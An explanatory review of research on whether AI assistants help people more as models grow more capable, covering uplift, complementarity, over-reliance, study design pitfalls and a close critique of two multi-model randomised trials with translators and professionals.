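# Does an AI assistant's help grow with the model's capability, and when does a weak model's help beat working alone?

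## What is compared: the person alone, the model alone and the two together

An AI assistant is a computer program that a person consults while doing a task, such as answering a question, drafting a document, writing code or checking work. Most current assistants run on a large language model, a system that learns to produce text from very large amounts of existing text. Developers release stronger models every few months. Employers, regulators and researchers want to know whether the people who use these models improve at the same pace, and whether a model less skilled than its user can still help.

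Suppose a group of accountants answers 100 questions on tax law without an AI model and gets 65% right. This score is the *human baseline*. The model alone gets 70% of the same questions right, which is the *model-alone baseline*. A second, comparable group of accountants can use the model and gets 73% right, which is the *assisted performance*. *Uplift* is assisted performance minus the human baseline, here 8 percentage points. *Complementarity* means that assisted performance is higher than both baselines, as it is here.

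### Beating the person and beating both

If the assisted accountants had scored 68%, uplift would still be 3 points, but there would be no complementarity. A firm that cared only about correct answers would then do better to let the model work alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, call uplift "human augmentation" and complementarity "human-AI synergy". They note that many studies measure only augmentation, which makes sense where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation.

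They also describe an experiment that produced both outcomes. People judged hotel reviews and bird photographs with the same interface, and on each task the AI system was right 73% of the time. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) adds seven cases from medicine. Clinicians gave a diagnosis unaided, saw the answer of a real or simulated AI system, and then gave a final diagnosis.

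| Task | Person alone | Model alone | Person with model | Complementarity | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | no | Vaccaro and colleagues |
| Bird photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% | yes | Vaccaro and colleagues |
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | no | Campagner and colleagues |
| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% | no | Campagner and colleagues |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | yes | Campagner and colleagues |
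| Endoscopy, bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | no | Campagner and colleagues |
| Endoscopy, inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | no | Campagner and colleagues |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | yes | Campagner and colleagues |
| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | yes | Campagner and colleagues |

In all nine cases, people did better with the model than without it. In only four did they also do better than the model alone, and in each of those four the model alone was less accurate than the people alone. This is partly because any improvement over a person's own score also beats a model that scores lower than the person, whereas beating a higher-scoring model takes an improvement larger than the gap between them.

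Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, write the condition for complementarity as L(pair) < min[L(human), L(AI)], where L is the error each makes on the same set of cases. They stress that a pair can meet this condition and still perform badly. A person who is right 30% of the time and a model that is right 35% of the time achieve complementarity if they are right 36% of the time together, but their advice would still be too unreliable to use. The condition also ignores the size of the gain and the time and effort it takes, and one can check it only once the correct answers are known.

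The human baseline needs as much care as the model's score, because it depends on who the people are, how long they have and whether they may use the internet. For example, an uplift of 8 points over accountants with a search engine is a different finding from the same uplift over students working from memory. Reports often leave out these details. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on benchmarks (standard tests) for models that interpret images. Only 49 gave a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit.

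"Weak" has two meanings in this field. A *smaller or older model* is weaker than other models, while a *weaker helper* has a model-alone baseline below its user's human baseline on the same task. A system with 73% accuracy is a weaker helper for the bird photographs, where people alone reach 81%, but not for the hotel reviews, where they reach 55%. A model can easily be weak in one sense but not the other, since an old language model may outscore a novice at tax law and the newest one may score below a specialist.

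### Measuring capability

*Capability* is how good a model is by itself. Researchers gauge it by training compute, parameter count, loss, benchmark score or release date, and these measures can rank the same two models differently.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For language models it is roughly six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compares compute with scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Compute accounted for 80–90% of performance at the frontier, but only 32% of the variation in scores across all 809 models. Even after adjustment for developer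 and release period, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency used compute 41 times as effectively as models at the 10th.

Parameter count misleads in a different way, because it tracks recall of facts more closely than reasoning. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) separates the two. Developers have learned to fit more reasoning into fewer parameters, so a 2026 model with 7 billion parameters can match a 2023 model with 70 billion on common benchmarks. They have not achieved the same compression for obscure facts. Across 93 models of known size, the share of these facts that a model could recall still rose with the logarithm of its parameter count. A new small model may therefore be as good as an old large one at helping with programming but worse at answering questions about obscure facts. The leading closed laboratories do not disclose parameter counts, so outsiders have only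 rough estimates for their models.

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. It falls predictably as developers add parameters and data, which makes it attractive for forecasting. But equal loss corresponds to equal capability only if the training data stay the same, as Lourie, Cho and colleagues point out in *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026). Loss is an even less reliable guide to performance on particular tasks. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) found that task performance closely followed a linear scaling law in only 39% of the cases they examined.

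Benchmark scores are closer to what a user cares about, though each benchmark covers only some kinds of work. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 among 17 benchmarks, so a model that does well on one usually does well on others. But in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, one general dimension captures only about half the variance in scores. A second, borderline dimension distinguishes models that are good at multi-step work with software tools but less good at vision and mathematics. For a study of uplift, the most relevant score is the model-alone baseline on the same tasks the participants do.

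Release date is the easiest measure of a model's capability to obtain. Mertens and colleagues estimate that a given MMLU-Pro score took 7.5 times as much compute in early 2023 as in late 2024, so newer models tend to be better for their size. But developers also release small, cheap models alongside large ones, so a newer model may be less capable than an older one. Users also change over the same months.

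None of these measures has units of constant size. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the measures put models roughly in order but cannot measure how far apart they are, because a step from 80% to 90% on a test may be a larger or smaller advance than one from 40% to 50%. "Uplift grows with capability" can safely mean that people gain more from a better model, but whether uplift grows in a straight line or levels off depends partly on the scale one picks.

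### Reliance and headroom

*Over-reliance* means doing worse than one would have done alone because one followed a wrong model. *Under-reliance* means staying wrong although the model was right. The knee scans in the table show both. Campagner and colleagues report 1,548 judgements by radiologists. In 284 of them, the radiologist was wrong at first and the model was right, but the radiologist switched to the right answer only 46 times and stayed wrong 238 times. In another 223, the radiologist was right at first and the model was wrong, and the radiologist switched to the wrong answer 21 times. The radiologists also lost 10 correct answers, on balance, by departing from answers they had shared with the model. The net gain was 15 correct judgements, or about one percentage point, although the model could have corrected 284.

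Researchers do not all count over-reliance this way. Of the 22 studies reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), ten counted any acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance, even if the person would have been wrong anyway. Another ten compared the person's first answer with the final one. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses a stricter definition, counting over-reliance only when someone starts out right, receives wrong advice and changes the answer. In 20 of the 22 studies, people answered alone before they saw the advice. This makes the stricter count possible, but it also makes people think first. Someone with a chatbot open may not do that, so these studies could understate over-reliance in ordinary use.

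*Headroom* is how far a result can still improve on a given task or measure. Accountants who score 65% have 35 points of headroom. At 96% they would have 4, so no model could give them an uplift of 8 points. Benchmarks have the same limit. Mertens and colleagues estimate that ten times the compute would raise a model's MMLU-Pro score from 50% to about 69%, but from 90% only to about 95%. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index partly because models get close to the maximum score on single benchmarks. A flat line in a study of uplift may therefore mean that better models stopped helping, or only that the task was too easy for the help to show.

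### What would show that uplift grows

In the most direct test, researchers randomly assign people to work with one of several models of different capability or without a model, and give everyone the same tasks. They also run each model alone on those tasks. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in skill and motivation, so differences in their results come from the models. Comparing the groups that have a model shows whether a better model leads to better work. Comparing the group without a model to the group with the least capable one shows whether that model helped, made no difference or did harm. Estimating a trend takes many models, as in the trials that gave professionals one of thirteen, because two models show only whether results rise or fall with capability.

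Most trials test a single model. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who had run or were running human uplift studies, which measure how access to an AI system changes people's performance relative to a control group. The interviews covered 16 such studies, with a median of 110 participants, and 15 were randomised trials that compared access to a language model with a control condition. A trial with one model can show that the model helped a particular group of people with particular tasks. Learning anything about the effect of capability requires comparing that trial with another, in which the people, the tasks and the rules for the control group are probably different. Repeating a trial for each new model is expensive because each repetition needs new participants.

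In a within-person design, each participant does some tasks with the model and some without, so differences in skill between people largely cancel out and the study needs fewer participants. *CentaurEval* (2025), a benchmark for programming with the assistant Copilot, rotates the tasks so that every problem appears equally often in each condition. It also includes a condition in which Copilot works alone, so it measures the person alone, the model alone and the two together on the same problems. The weaknesses of a within-person design are that people carry over what they learn from one task to the next and may refuse to work without the model.

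METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that some programmers were unwilling to work without AI. It paid experienced programmers to submit tasks of their own choosing and randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task. In its study of early 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI. In a second study, which began in August 2025 with newer tools, ten returning programmers took an estimated 18% less time with AI and 47 new ones took 4% less, though both confidence intervals include no effect. These results are consistent with uplift growing with capability, but METR calls the data very weak evidence for the size of any change. Pay had fallen from $150 to $50 an hour, and some programmers stayed away, while 30–50% held back tasks, because they did not want to work without AI. AI probably helps most on the tasks they held back, so the second study likely understates the gain.

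Natural experiments avoid some of these problems. A company may give a new tool to one office months before another because of server capacity or geography, and the office that waits serves as the comparison group. Such a comparison covers real work by the people being studied. But a first roll-out compares having a model with having none. Only a staggered upgrade from one model to a better one directly tests the effect of capability. The comparison also fails if managers choose the most promising office to go first.

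Observational comparisons are weaker evidence because people choose their own tools. Those who pay for the best model may be more skilled or have harder work, and usage data seldom separate these differences from the model's effect. METR notes that the programming agent Claude Code writes about 4% of the code changes on the code-hosting site GitHub. That figure measures adoption and cannot show whether performance improved.

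### What goes wrong in practice

Even in a well-designed trial, researchers may not control the software they are testing. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues saw a public model start refusing more requests after an unannounced update. If an update reaches every participant at the same time, the comparison with the control group is still valid, but it describes a model that changed during the trial. If participants use different versions, the groups are no longer comparable. Updates are a particular problem in trials of several models, because they can change the gap in capability being studied. The interviewees propose that developers keep fixed versions available until a study ends.

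People in the control group may use AI anyway. Someone in a drug trial's control group can rarely get the drug, whereas anyone with internet access can open a chatbot. Researchers restrict laptops, block websites, monitor participants, and offer amnesty to those who admit to cheating, whose data they can then drop. Undetected cheating usually shrinks the measured uplift, and probably shrinks it more as free models improve. Suppose a later group of accountants "without AI" scores 70% because some of them cheat, while the assisted group rises from 73% to 75%. Measured uplift falls from 8 points to 5, even though the people with the model did better than before.

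Skill in using AI differs between people and grows over time. One interviewee expected little uplift for a complete novice and possibly much more for the same person six months later. If researchers compare a new model tested on experienced users with an older model tested on beginners, they will credit the new model with some of the gains that came from the users' skill. To avoid this, they can measure that skill, train everyone beforehand, or balance the groups by experience.

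Expectations are harder to control for, because participants know whether they have an assistant, and believing that it will help may change how they work. In trials of several models, researchers can at least hide which model each person has.

The people in a trial may also differ from the people researchers want to study. One interviewee studied law students because practising lawyers cost too much. A trial that lasts an afternoon measures only how well people perform with a model now, and another interviewee complained that readers confuse this with how well they would perform after several years of practice.

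## Why help should grow with capability, and where the argument can fail

The usual argument that uplift grows with capability has four premises:

1. A more capable model gives better answers to the user's questions.
2. The user manages to get those answers out of it.
3. The user recognises the better answers and adopts them.
4. The task leaves headroom for a better result.

If all four hold, a better model leads to better work. But any one of them can fail while the other three hold.

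### What would make each premise false

A model's benchmark scores may rise without its answers improving on the user's task. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) presents a mathematical model of a worker who sets up projects, hands them to an AI system and reviews the output. The system has a "scaling factor", the rate at which extra scale turns into success on a particular task. The same system can have a high factor for one kind of work and a low one for another.

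The answers may also improve only where the user did not need help. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the value of a model's information alone from the value it adds to what the user already knows. For example, a model that interprets an X-ray may be useful to a novice but add almost nothing for an expert who has read the same X-ray. If the next model reads X-rays better, its benchmark score will rise much more than the expert's accuracy.

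The second premise fails if users cannot get the answers that the benchmark measured. This happened in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), which collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. On two sets of factual questions, the models could search the web when the researchers tested them alone, but the participants' assistants could not. Users can also get worse answers by writing poor prompts, and a better model may need different prompts from the ones they are used to.

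*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates two ways adoption can go wrong. People may follow the model too often or too rarely overall, or they may follow it at a sensible rate but on the wrong items. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, found a lot of the second problem on 122 items where the model had low confidence. Participants who saw the model's two best candidate answers adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when the suggestion was right and 61% when it was wrong. People can also fail to use correct answers. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), question-answering teams switched to a correct answer 82% of the time when two AI systems agreed on it, but only 45% when the systems disagreed and one was right.

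Headroom is the easiest premise to check, and many tasks lack it. Shi and colleagues reviewed more than forty benchmarks and accepted only those on which a test model scored below 70%. They most often rejected benchmarks because models already did too well. On a test of spotting backdoors in code, for example, the model scored 95.8%. This selection makes sense for a study of how people and models can complement each other, but it means the results come from unusually hard tasks and may not carry over to routine work that people and models both do well.

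### From the model's accuracy to the user's

For questions with a right answer, a short formula links the model's accuracy to the user's. Sort the questions into those the model gets right, a share *a* of the total, and those it gets wrong, a share 1 − *a*. Let *q1* be the assisted user's accuracy on the questions the model gets right, and *q0* the user's accuracy on the questions it gets wrong. Assisted accuracy *T* is the average of the two, weighted by how common each kind of question is:

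T = a·q1 + (1 − a)·q0

This is true of any user, because it only splits the total into two parts. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether the prices of used cars were reasonable or too high, and gave them advice from a model that was right 75% of the time. People who saw only the model's verdict were right on 67.8% of the cars where the advice was right and 43.8% of those where it was wrong, so *T* was 0.75 × 0.678 + 0.25 × 0.438, or 61.8%. Another group also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and the specifications, with explanations. Its *q1* was higher, at 77.4%, but its *q0* was lower, at 35.4%, and *T* came to 66.9%. The extra information made people follow the advice more often whether or not it was right, which raised *T* because the advice was usually right. Both groups would have done better, at 75%, by copying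 the model every time. Nobody worked without the model, so the experiment measures assisted performance but not uplift.

If *q1* and *q0* stay fixed while the model improves, each extra point of model accuracy raises *T* by *q1* − *q0* points. At the rates in the used-car experiment, the gain would be 0.24 points for the first group and 0.42 for the second.

A steep slope does not mean people are using the model well. Someone who copies every answer has a *q1* of 1 and a *q0* of 0, so the slope is 1 and their accuracy rises as much as the model's, though they contribute nothing. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, prove a related result for decisions with two options. If people cannot tell right advice from wrong, their expected accuracy never exceeds the model's, and they get closest to it by always following the advice.

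In practice, *q1* and *q0* will probably change as the model improves. Suppose the accountants from the earlier example, who score 65% alone, move from a model that is right 70% of the time to one that is right 90% of the time. They follow the better model more readily, so *q1* rises, but they catch a smaller share of its errors, so *q0* falls. The numbers in this table are invented for illustration.

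| | Older model | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| Model-alone baseline (a) | 70% | 90% |
| User's accuracy where the model is right (q1) | 85% | 90% |
| User's accuracy where the model is wrong (q0) | 45% | 20% |
| Assisted performance (T) | 73% | 83% |
| Human baseline | 65% | 65% |
| Uplift | 8 points | 18 points |
| Assisted performance minus model-alone baseline | +3 points | −7 points |

Uplift more than doubles, yet the accountants go from scoring higher than the model alone to scoring lower. Out of 1,000 questions, they correct 135 of the older model's 300 errors but change 105 of its 700 right answers to wrong ones, a net gain of 30 right answers over the model alone. With the better model, they correct only 20 of its 100 errors and change 90 of its 900 right answers to wrong ones, a net loss of 70.

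If both rates had stayed at their old values, *T* would have reached 81%. The 5-point rise in *q1* adds 4.5 points to this, while the 25-point fall in *q0* removes only 2.5, because the better model is wrong on only a tenth of the questions. A firm that looked only at average accuracy could easily miss that its accountants had almost stopped catching errors, which would matter a great deal if some of those errors were very expensive.

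The more accurate a model is, the less often people can override it and still outperform it. Schoeffer and colleagues also show that, on decisions with two options, people who follow a 70% accurate model less than 40% of the time cannot beat it, even if they choose perfectly when to follow it. For a 90% accurate model, that threshold rises to 80%.

### Why users may catch fewer of a better model's errors

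The first reason is that people check less when checking seldom finds anything. Suppose a firm pays a worker a fixed amount for each correct answer. Checking raises the worker's pay only when the model was wrong, so if the model's error rate falls from 30% to 10%, the firm must triple the amount to make the same checking worthwhile. In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove that under any payment rule based only on accuracy, the pay needed to sustain a given level of checking grows without limit as the error rate approaches zero. Their proof assumes workers who know the error rate and care only about money and effort, which leaves out professional pride and the fear of being sued. They suggest planting some wrong answers among the model's real ones and paying a bonus for correcting them. The reward for checking then depends on how many wrong answers the firm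 plants rather than on the model's accuracy.

Schoeffer and colleagues cite similar findings from research on older kinds of automation, where people soon over-rely on automation that performs well and under-rely on automation that performs badly. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes experienced developers who take shortcuts, treating a coding agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it will do and assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests. Even people who keep checking carefully may catch a smaller share of errors as errors become rarer, because human inspectors are disproportionately likely to miss rare targets, as *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out.

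Shi and colleagues provide the largest set of measurements of *q0*, using the majority answer of three people for each item. On items that Anthropic's model Sonnet got wrong, people were right 36.7% of the time without help and 20.6% with help from Sonnet, which showed them up to three candidate answers. On items that Google's Gemini got wrong, accuracy was 36.2% without help and 21.8% with a different kind of help from Gemini. On the items the models got right, accuracy was 7.3 points higher with Sonnet's help and 11.5 points higher with Gemini's. These results show that help can lower *q0*, but because they compare help with no help, they are little evidence of whether a better model lowers it further. People were also not randomly assigned to the conditions, so some of the difference may come from who took part.

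Having an assistant does not always make people less vigilant. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), a study of legal review, users caught most of the assistant's mistakes, and people with the assistant generally did better than people alone or the assistant alone.

The second reason is that the questions a better model still gets wrong tend to be harder for people too. Suppose the older model's 300 errors consist of 200 easier questions, on which the accountants are right 57.5% of the time, and 100 harder ones, on which they are right 20% of the time. Their average over all 300 is 45%. If the better model solves the 200 easier questions, *q0* falls to 20% even though the accountants check exactly as carefully as before. (These numbers are again invented.)

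This depends on *error overlap*, which is how often the person and the model get the same items wrong. The overlap appears to be substantial. In Shi and colleagues' study, people without help were right on 62.5% of all items but only 36.7% of those Sonnet got wrong. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) found the same pattern on 160 problems that ask for the best explanation of some facts. People were right on 82.5% of the problems that the model DeepSeek-R1 solved and 47.8% of those it failed, which is below chance. On problems that at least three quarters of the models failed, people were right 48.7% of the time.

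Because of error overlap, a slope *q1* − *q0* measured with one model also tends to overstate what people will gain from the next one. Shi and colleagues' figures imply that people without help were right on about 76% of the items Sonnet got right, so the slope would be about 0.4. But these people never saw Sonnet's answers, so a better Sonnet could not have raised their scores. With their total unchanged, *q1* or *q0* would have to fall as the model improved.

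But the overlap is far from complete. People without help were right on 12.7% of all items while Sonnet was wrong, and the two models' errors were more correlated with each other than with those people's errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models share more of their errors with one another. This suggests that a second strong model may be a poor substitute for a person who checks the first, though it does not show that more accurate models also share more errors with people.

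To separate the two reasons, researchers could compare users of an older model with users of a better one on questions that both models get wrong, so that the questions are equally hard for both groups. If users of the better model still did worse, the likely cause would be less careful checking or more convincing wrong answers.

### The shapes uplift can take

If the model's answers improve steadily and *q1* and *q0* stay fixed, uplift rises in a straight line. Amin and colleagues show that for an ideal user, who knows exactly how far to trust the model on each point, a more capable model always helps more. Even then, the gains eventually shrink because the user's error can't fall below zero.

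Uplift may also be zero below some threshold of model capability. The simplest cause is that the first premise fails because the model's answers are too poor, or too familiar to the user, to add anything. The user then ignores the model and loses only the time spent consulting it. If the user follows the model anyway, uplift is negative below the threshold, and the premise about adoption also fails.

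Amin and colleagues work out such a case. A person and a model each estimate an unknown quantity from a set of clues, and some of the model's clues are ones the person already has. The person treats the model as an independent second opinion, so counts the shared clues twice. Even a very weak model helps if fewer than half of its clues are shared, but a weak model makes the person's estimates worse if more than half are. In one of their examples, the person's evidence is as precise as the background knowledge available to everyone, and 67% of the model's clues are shared. By their formula, the model starts to help once its evidence is 0.68 times as precise as the person's. From about 1.1 times, the model alone does better than the two together, so working together is the best choice only within this narrow range. They also argue that the shared proportion stays about the same across generations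 of models that draw on the same sources, so building larger models may not be enough to solve the problem.

The quality of people's work stayed flat in the trials with thirteen models, and a plateau like this could have several causes. The task may leave no room for improvement, or users may keep asking a better model only for what the old one could do. Users may also spoil some of the model's right answers. As *a* approaches 1, *T* approaches *q1*, so accountants who spoil 10% of those answers would score 90% even with a perfect model.

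When the aim is to finish more work, help can also plateau because of the time people must spend on each project. Qi and Wang assume that each project takes the worker a fixed setup time, plus as much review as the worker chooses. A better system lets the worker review less and take on more projects. Once review time reaches zero, the number of projects depends only on setup time, and further improvement can only raise the share that succeed. With a setup time of one unit, their formula implies that the worker should stop reviewing as soon as the system is right half the time. This seems far too early for most real work, and it follows from their assumption that a failed project does no harm beyond the time spent on it. In medicine or law, where an error can do lasting harm, review would remain worthwhile at much higher levels of accuracy.

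Uplift can fall as the model improves if users overestimate it. Qi and Wang call this the "scaling paradox". Their formula can illustrate it with a setup time of one unit, 100 units of working time, and a worker who thinks the scaling factor is twice its true value. With a useless system, the worker completes about 32 projects successfully. As the system improves, that number rises to about 34, then falls to about 29 when the worker believes the system is right half the time and stops reviewing. The system is actually right only 29% of the time at that point. The number of successes then rises again as the system improves, because the worker has no review left to cut. A worker who underrates the system avoids the dip but gains more slowly than one who judges it correctly.

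## Professional work with thirteen models

Two randomised trials come close to directly testing whether more capable models help people more. Each gave professionals one of thirteen language models or no model, and measured how long they took and how good their work was. In the first, translators worked faster and better with models trained on more compute. In the second, consultants, data analysts and managers may have worked faster with better models, but their work was no better, even though the models' own answers improved steeply.

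### Translators

For *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2024) recruited 300 professional translators on the freelancing sites Freelancer and Fiverr to translate short English texts into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. All had at least a year of professional experience, and more than 70% had at least three. Each translated one text without any software and then five more, either with a model or without one, for a total of 1,800 translations. The texts were business, academic and literary passages that took about ten minutes each. Three experienced translators graded every translation out of seven. Participants earned $10 for the whole set, plus $2 for each text with an average grade of 6 or more, so the bonuses could more than double their pay.

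Having a model cut the average time per text from 601 to 414 seconds, or 31%. The average grade rose from 4.51 to 4.71, but this difference could easily be chance, because people without a model did only 108 of the 1,500 translations after the first. Grades also differed a lot between languages: Arabic translations scored about 1.7 points below Spanish ones. After adjustment for language and text, the gain was 0.24 points and unlikely to be chance.

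Among translators who had a model, those whose model was trained with more compute worked faster and better. For every tenfold increase in compute, they took 51 seconds less per text, a reduction Merali reports as 12.3%. Their grades rose by 0.25 points, or 0.18 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the grades were spread). Earnings per minute, which reflect both speed and quality, rose by 16.1%. In a second analysis, which used the logarithm of time, the time saving was about 9%. The 9% figure is better for comparison with the later trial, which used the same method.

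The largest model used somewhat more than a hundred times as much compute as the smallest. If the models were spread evenly over that range, the trend implies an average grade of about 4.5 with the smallest and 5.0 with the largest. Translators without a model averaged 4.51, so the smallest models probably saved time without improving the translations.

The extra speed went mostly to the slower translators. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Impacts* (2024), Merali split the participants at the median time on the first text, calling the faster half high-skilled and the slower half low-skilled. A tenfold increase in compute cut the faster half's time by 4.9% and the slower half's by 21.1%. If both halves gained equally, a gap this large would appear by chance about 1.7% of the time (p = 0.017). The trial's registration had listed a comparison by ability among its main analyses, so the result is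 less likely to have come from searching the data for a pattern. But the split is based on speed rather than quality, so a slow, excellent translator counts as low-skilled. The result therefore does not show that better models help bad translators most.

The reported standard errors also appear to treat each person's five translations as independent. They are not fully independent, because some people are consistently faster than others, so the estimates are probably less precise than reported.

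### Speed in the second trial

In a later paper, also called *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) repeated the design with more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, most of them from the online research platform Prolific. Participants had to earn more than $40,000 a year, have at least a year of experience and pass a screening survey that rejected about 90% of applicants. The models ranged from Meta's Llama 2 to OpenAI's GPT-5.

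Each profession had three tasks, nine in all, which took about 26 minutes on average. In one, a data analyst had to interpret a test of four checkout pages for an online grocer. In another, a manager had to choose between three steel suppliers. Experts with more than five years in the field graded the work out of seven. Participants earned $15 for acceptable work and another $15 if it scored 5 or more.

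The paper's headline estimate is that people with a model earned 81% more base pay per minute than people without one, which makes the time saving sound larger than it was. Base pay was the same for everyone whose work was acceptable, so pay per minute could rise only if some people finished sooner. The average time fell by only 143 seconds, from a little under 27 minutes, and even that could be chance. Average pay per minute rose much more because it gives great weight to people who finish very quickly. If two people each take 25 minutes, their average pay is $0.60 a minute. If one takes 5 minutes and the other 45, their average time is the same but their average pay is $1.67 a minute. The 81% is also higher because the adjusted estimate starts from only $0.69 a minute. The raw average rose by a similar dollar amount, from $0.98 to $1.47 a minute, but that is a 50% increase.

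People took about 8% less time for each year later that their model was released (p ≈ 0.04), and Merali extends this trend into a projection of national productivity. However, the analysis includes people who had no model and treats them as if they had one released in November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out. A one-off gain from having any model would therefore also look like steady progress from year to year.

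The grades suggest that this problem could be serious. On tasks without outside tools, the same method shows grades rising by 0.38 points per year of model release date. But among people who had a model, grades on those tasks did not rise with compute. Both results could be true, because newer models might be better for reasons other than compute. Still, some of the 8% probably comes from having a model rather than from having a newer one. A release-date trend among model users alone would help settle this, but the paper does not give one.

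Among model users in the second trial, ten times the compute went with about 6% less time, but the estimate is very imprecise (p ≈ 0.31). The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about 16% less time to 6% more. The translators' 9% reduction is well within that range, so the two trials' results on speed are compatible. The second trial had only 316 tasks done with a model, against 1,392 in the first, which is too few to show whether more compute saved these professionals any time.

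The same imprecision makes the paper's split of progress between compute and algorithms unreliable. Training compute grew about sixfold a year among the models in the trial. At 6% less time per tenfold increase, this would account for 4.8 points of the 8.3% yearly gain, and Merali attributes the other 3.5 points to better algorithms. The abstract puts the shares at 56% and 44%, though these figures give 58% and 42%. The effect of compute could be anywhere from zero to more than twice the estimate, so its share could be anything from none of the gain to all of it. The share for algorithms is the remainder, so it also includes any distortion from the way the trend treats people without a model.

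### Tasks that needed tools

Four of the nine tasks were "agentic", here meaning that people had to take several steps with outside tools or documents. For example, one manager's task included making a Gantt chart (a project timetable), and one analyst's task required finding figures in a long International Monetary Fund report and calculating correlations.

A model helped much less on the tasks with tools, where it raised total earnings, including bonuses, by $0.34 a minute, compared with $1.58 on the other five (p = 0.043 for the difference). Grades rose by 0.27 points on the tasks with tools and 0.82 on the others, although that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.11). Participants had only a text chat window, so the model could explain how to make a chart but could not open the spreadsheet and make it. Current agents can work in the spreadsheet directly, so the result probably understates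 how much they would help.

The trial supports the claim that having a model at all helps less on tasks with tools, but it is much less clear that the help also grows more slowly with capability. Qi and Wang cite the trial as evidence that the gains from scaling diminish in agentic work, and its main estimates agree. For each year later that a model was released, time fell by 10.7% on tasks without tools and by 4.8% on tasks with them. But after adjustment for the participants' backgrounds, both figures are about 10%. Among people who had a model, ten times the compute was associated with 5% less time on tasks without tools and 7% less on tasks with them, and neither effect is distinguishable from zero.

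### Better models, the same grades

Merali also collected answers that eleven of the models produced alone on the five tasks without tools. Experts graded these answers by the same standard as the participants' work, so these tasks have a human baseline, a model-alone baseline and a measure of assisted performance.

People without a model averaged 3.52 out of 7. Grades for the models' own work rose by 0.51 points for every tenfold increase in compute, and the best models averaged above 6. People who had a model averaged about 4.35, whichever model they used.

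| Grade out of 7 | With the weakest models | With the strongest models |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Model alone | 3.3 to 3.7 | 5.0 to 6.0 |
| Person with model | about 4.3 | about 4.3 |
| Uplift | about +0.8 | about +0.8 |
| Assisted performance minus model-alone baseline | +0.6 to +1.0 | −0.7 to −1.7 |

People working with the weakest models achieved complementarity, meaning they earned higher grades than either people or models alone. The lowest model grades were slightly below the human baseline, so some of these models may have raised people's grades despite being weaker than the people they helped. The strongest models raised people's grades by the same amount, but people using them did not outperform the models alone. Vaccaro and colleagues also found no complementarity on average across the 106 experiments they reviewed.

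The paper's explanation is that people improved mediocre drafts and made excellent ones worse. That may be right, but nobody graded the drafts participants worked from. The model-alone grades come from separate runs in which the model received the full task, while participants could ask it for anything. Some participants with a strong model may therefore never have received a draft that would have earned a 6, while others may have received one and made it worse.

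The sample is also small, with 167 assisted tasks, or about thirteen per model. The estimated change in assisted grades is −0.03 points for each tenfold increase in compute, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.33 to +0.27. This is good evidence that people's work improved more slowly than the models' own answers, but weaker evidence that people's work did not improve at all.

### Why the participants might have fallen short

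The bonus may have encouraged people to stop early. A grade of 5 doubled their pay and a grade of 6 or 7 added nothing, so they had little reason to polish work they thought was good enough. This could explain grades that level off at 5, but it does not explain an average of 4.35 well, because most people with a strong model could probably have earned the bonus by submitting its answer unchanged. But they had to guess how the graders would judge their work, and some may have expected a 5 for a memo that earned a 4.

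The trial offers little sign that people instead used better models to save time, which would have meant finishing sooner with the same grades. On the tasks without tools, a tenfold increase in compute was associated with 5% less time among model users, and only 1% less after adjusting for their backgrounds. Both estimates have wide margins of error. Besides, the fastest way to finish would have been to copy the model's answer, which would have raised grades.

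The chat window is a better explanation for the weak results on tasks with tools than for the flat grades, because the other five tasks came with almost everything a model needed, and participants could paste it in. But a participant who described a task in their own words might have left out some of the requirements and received a worse answer than the model produced from the full brief.

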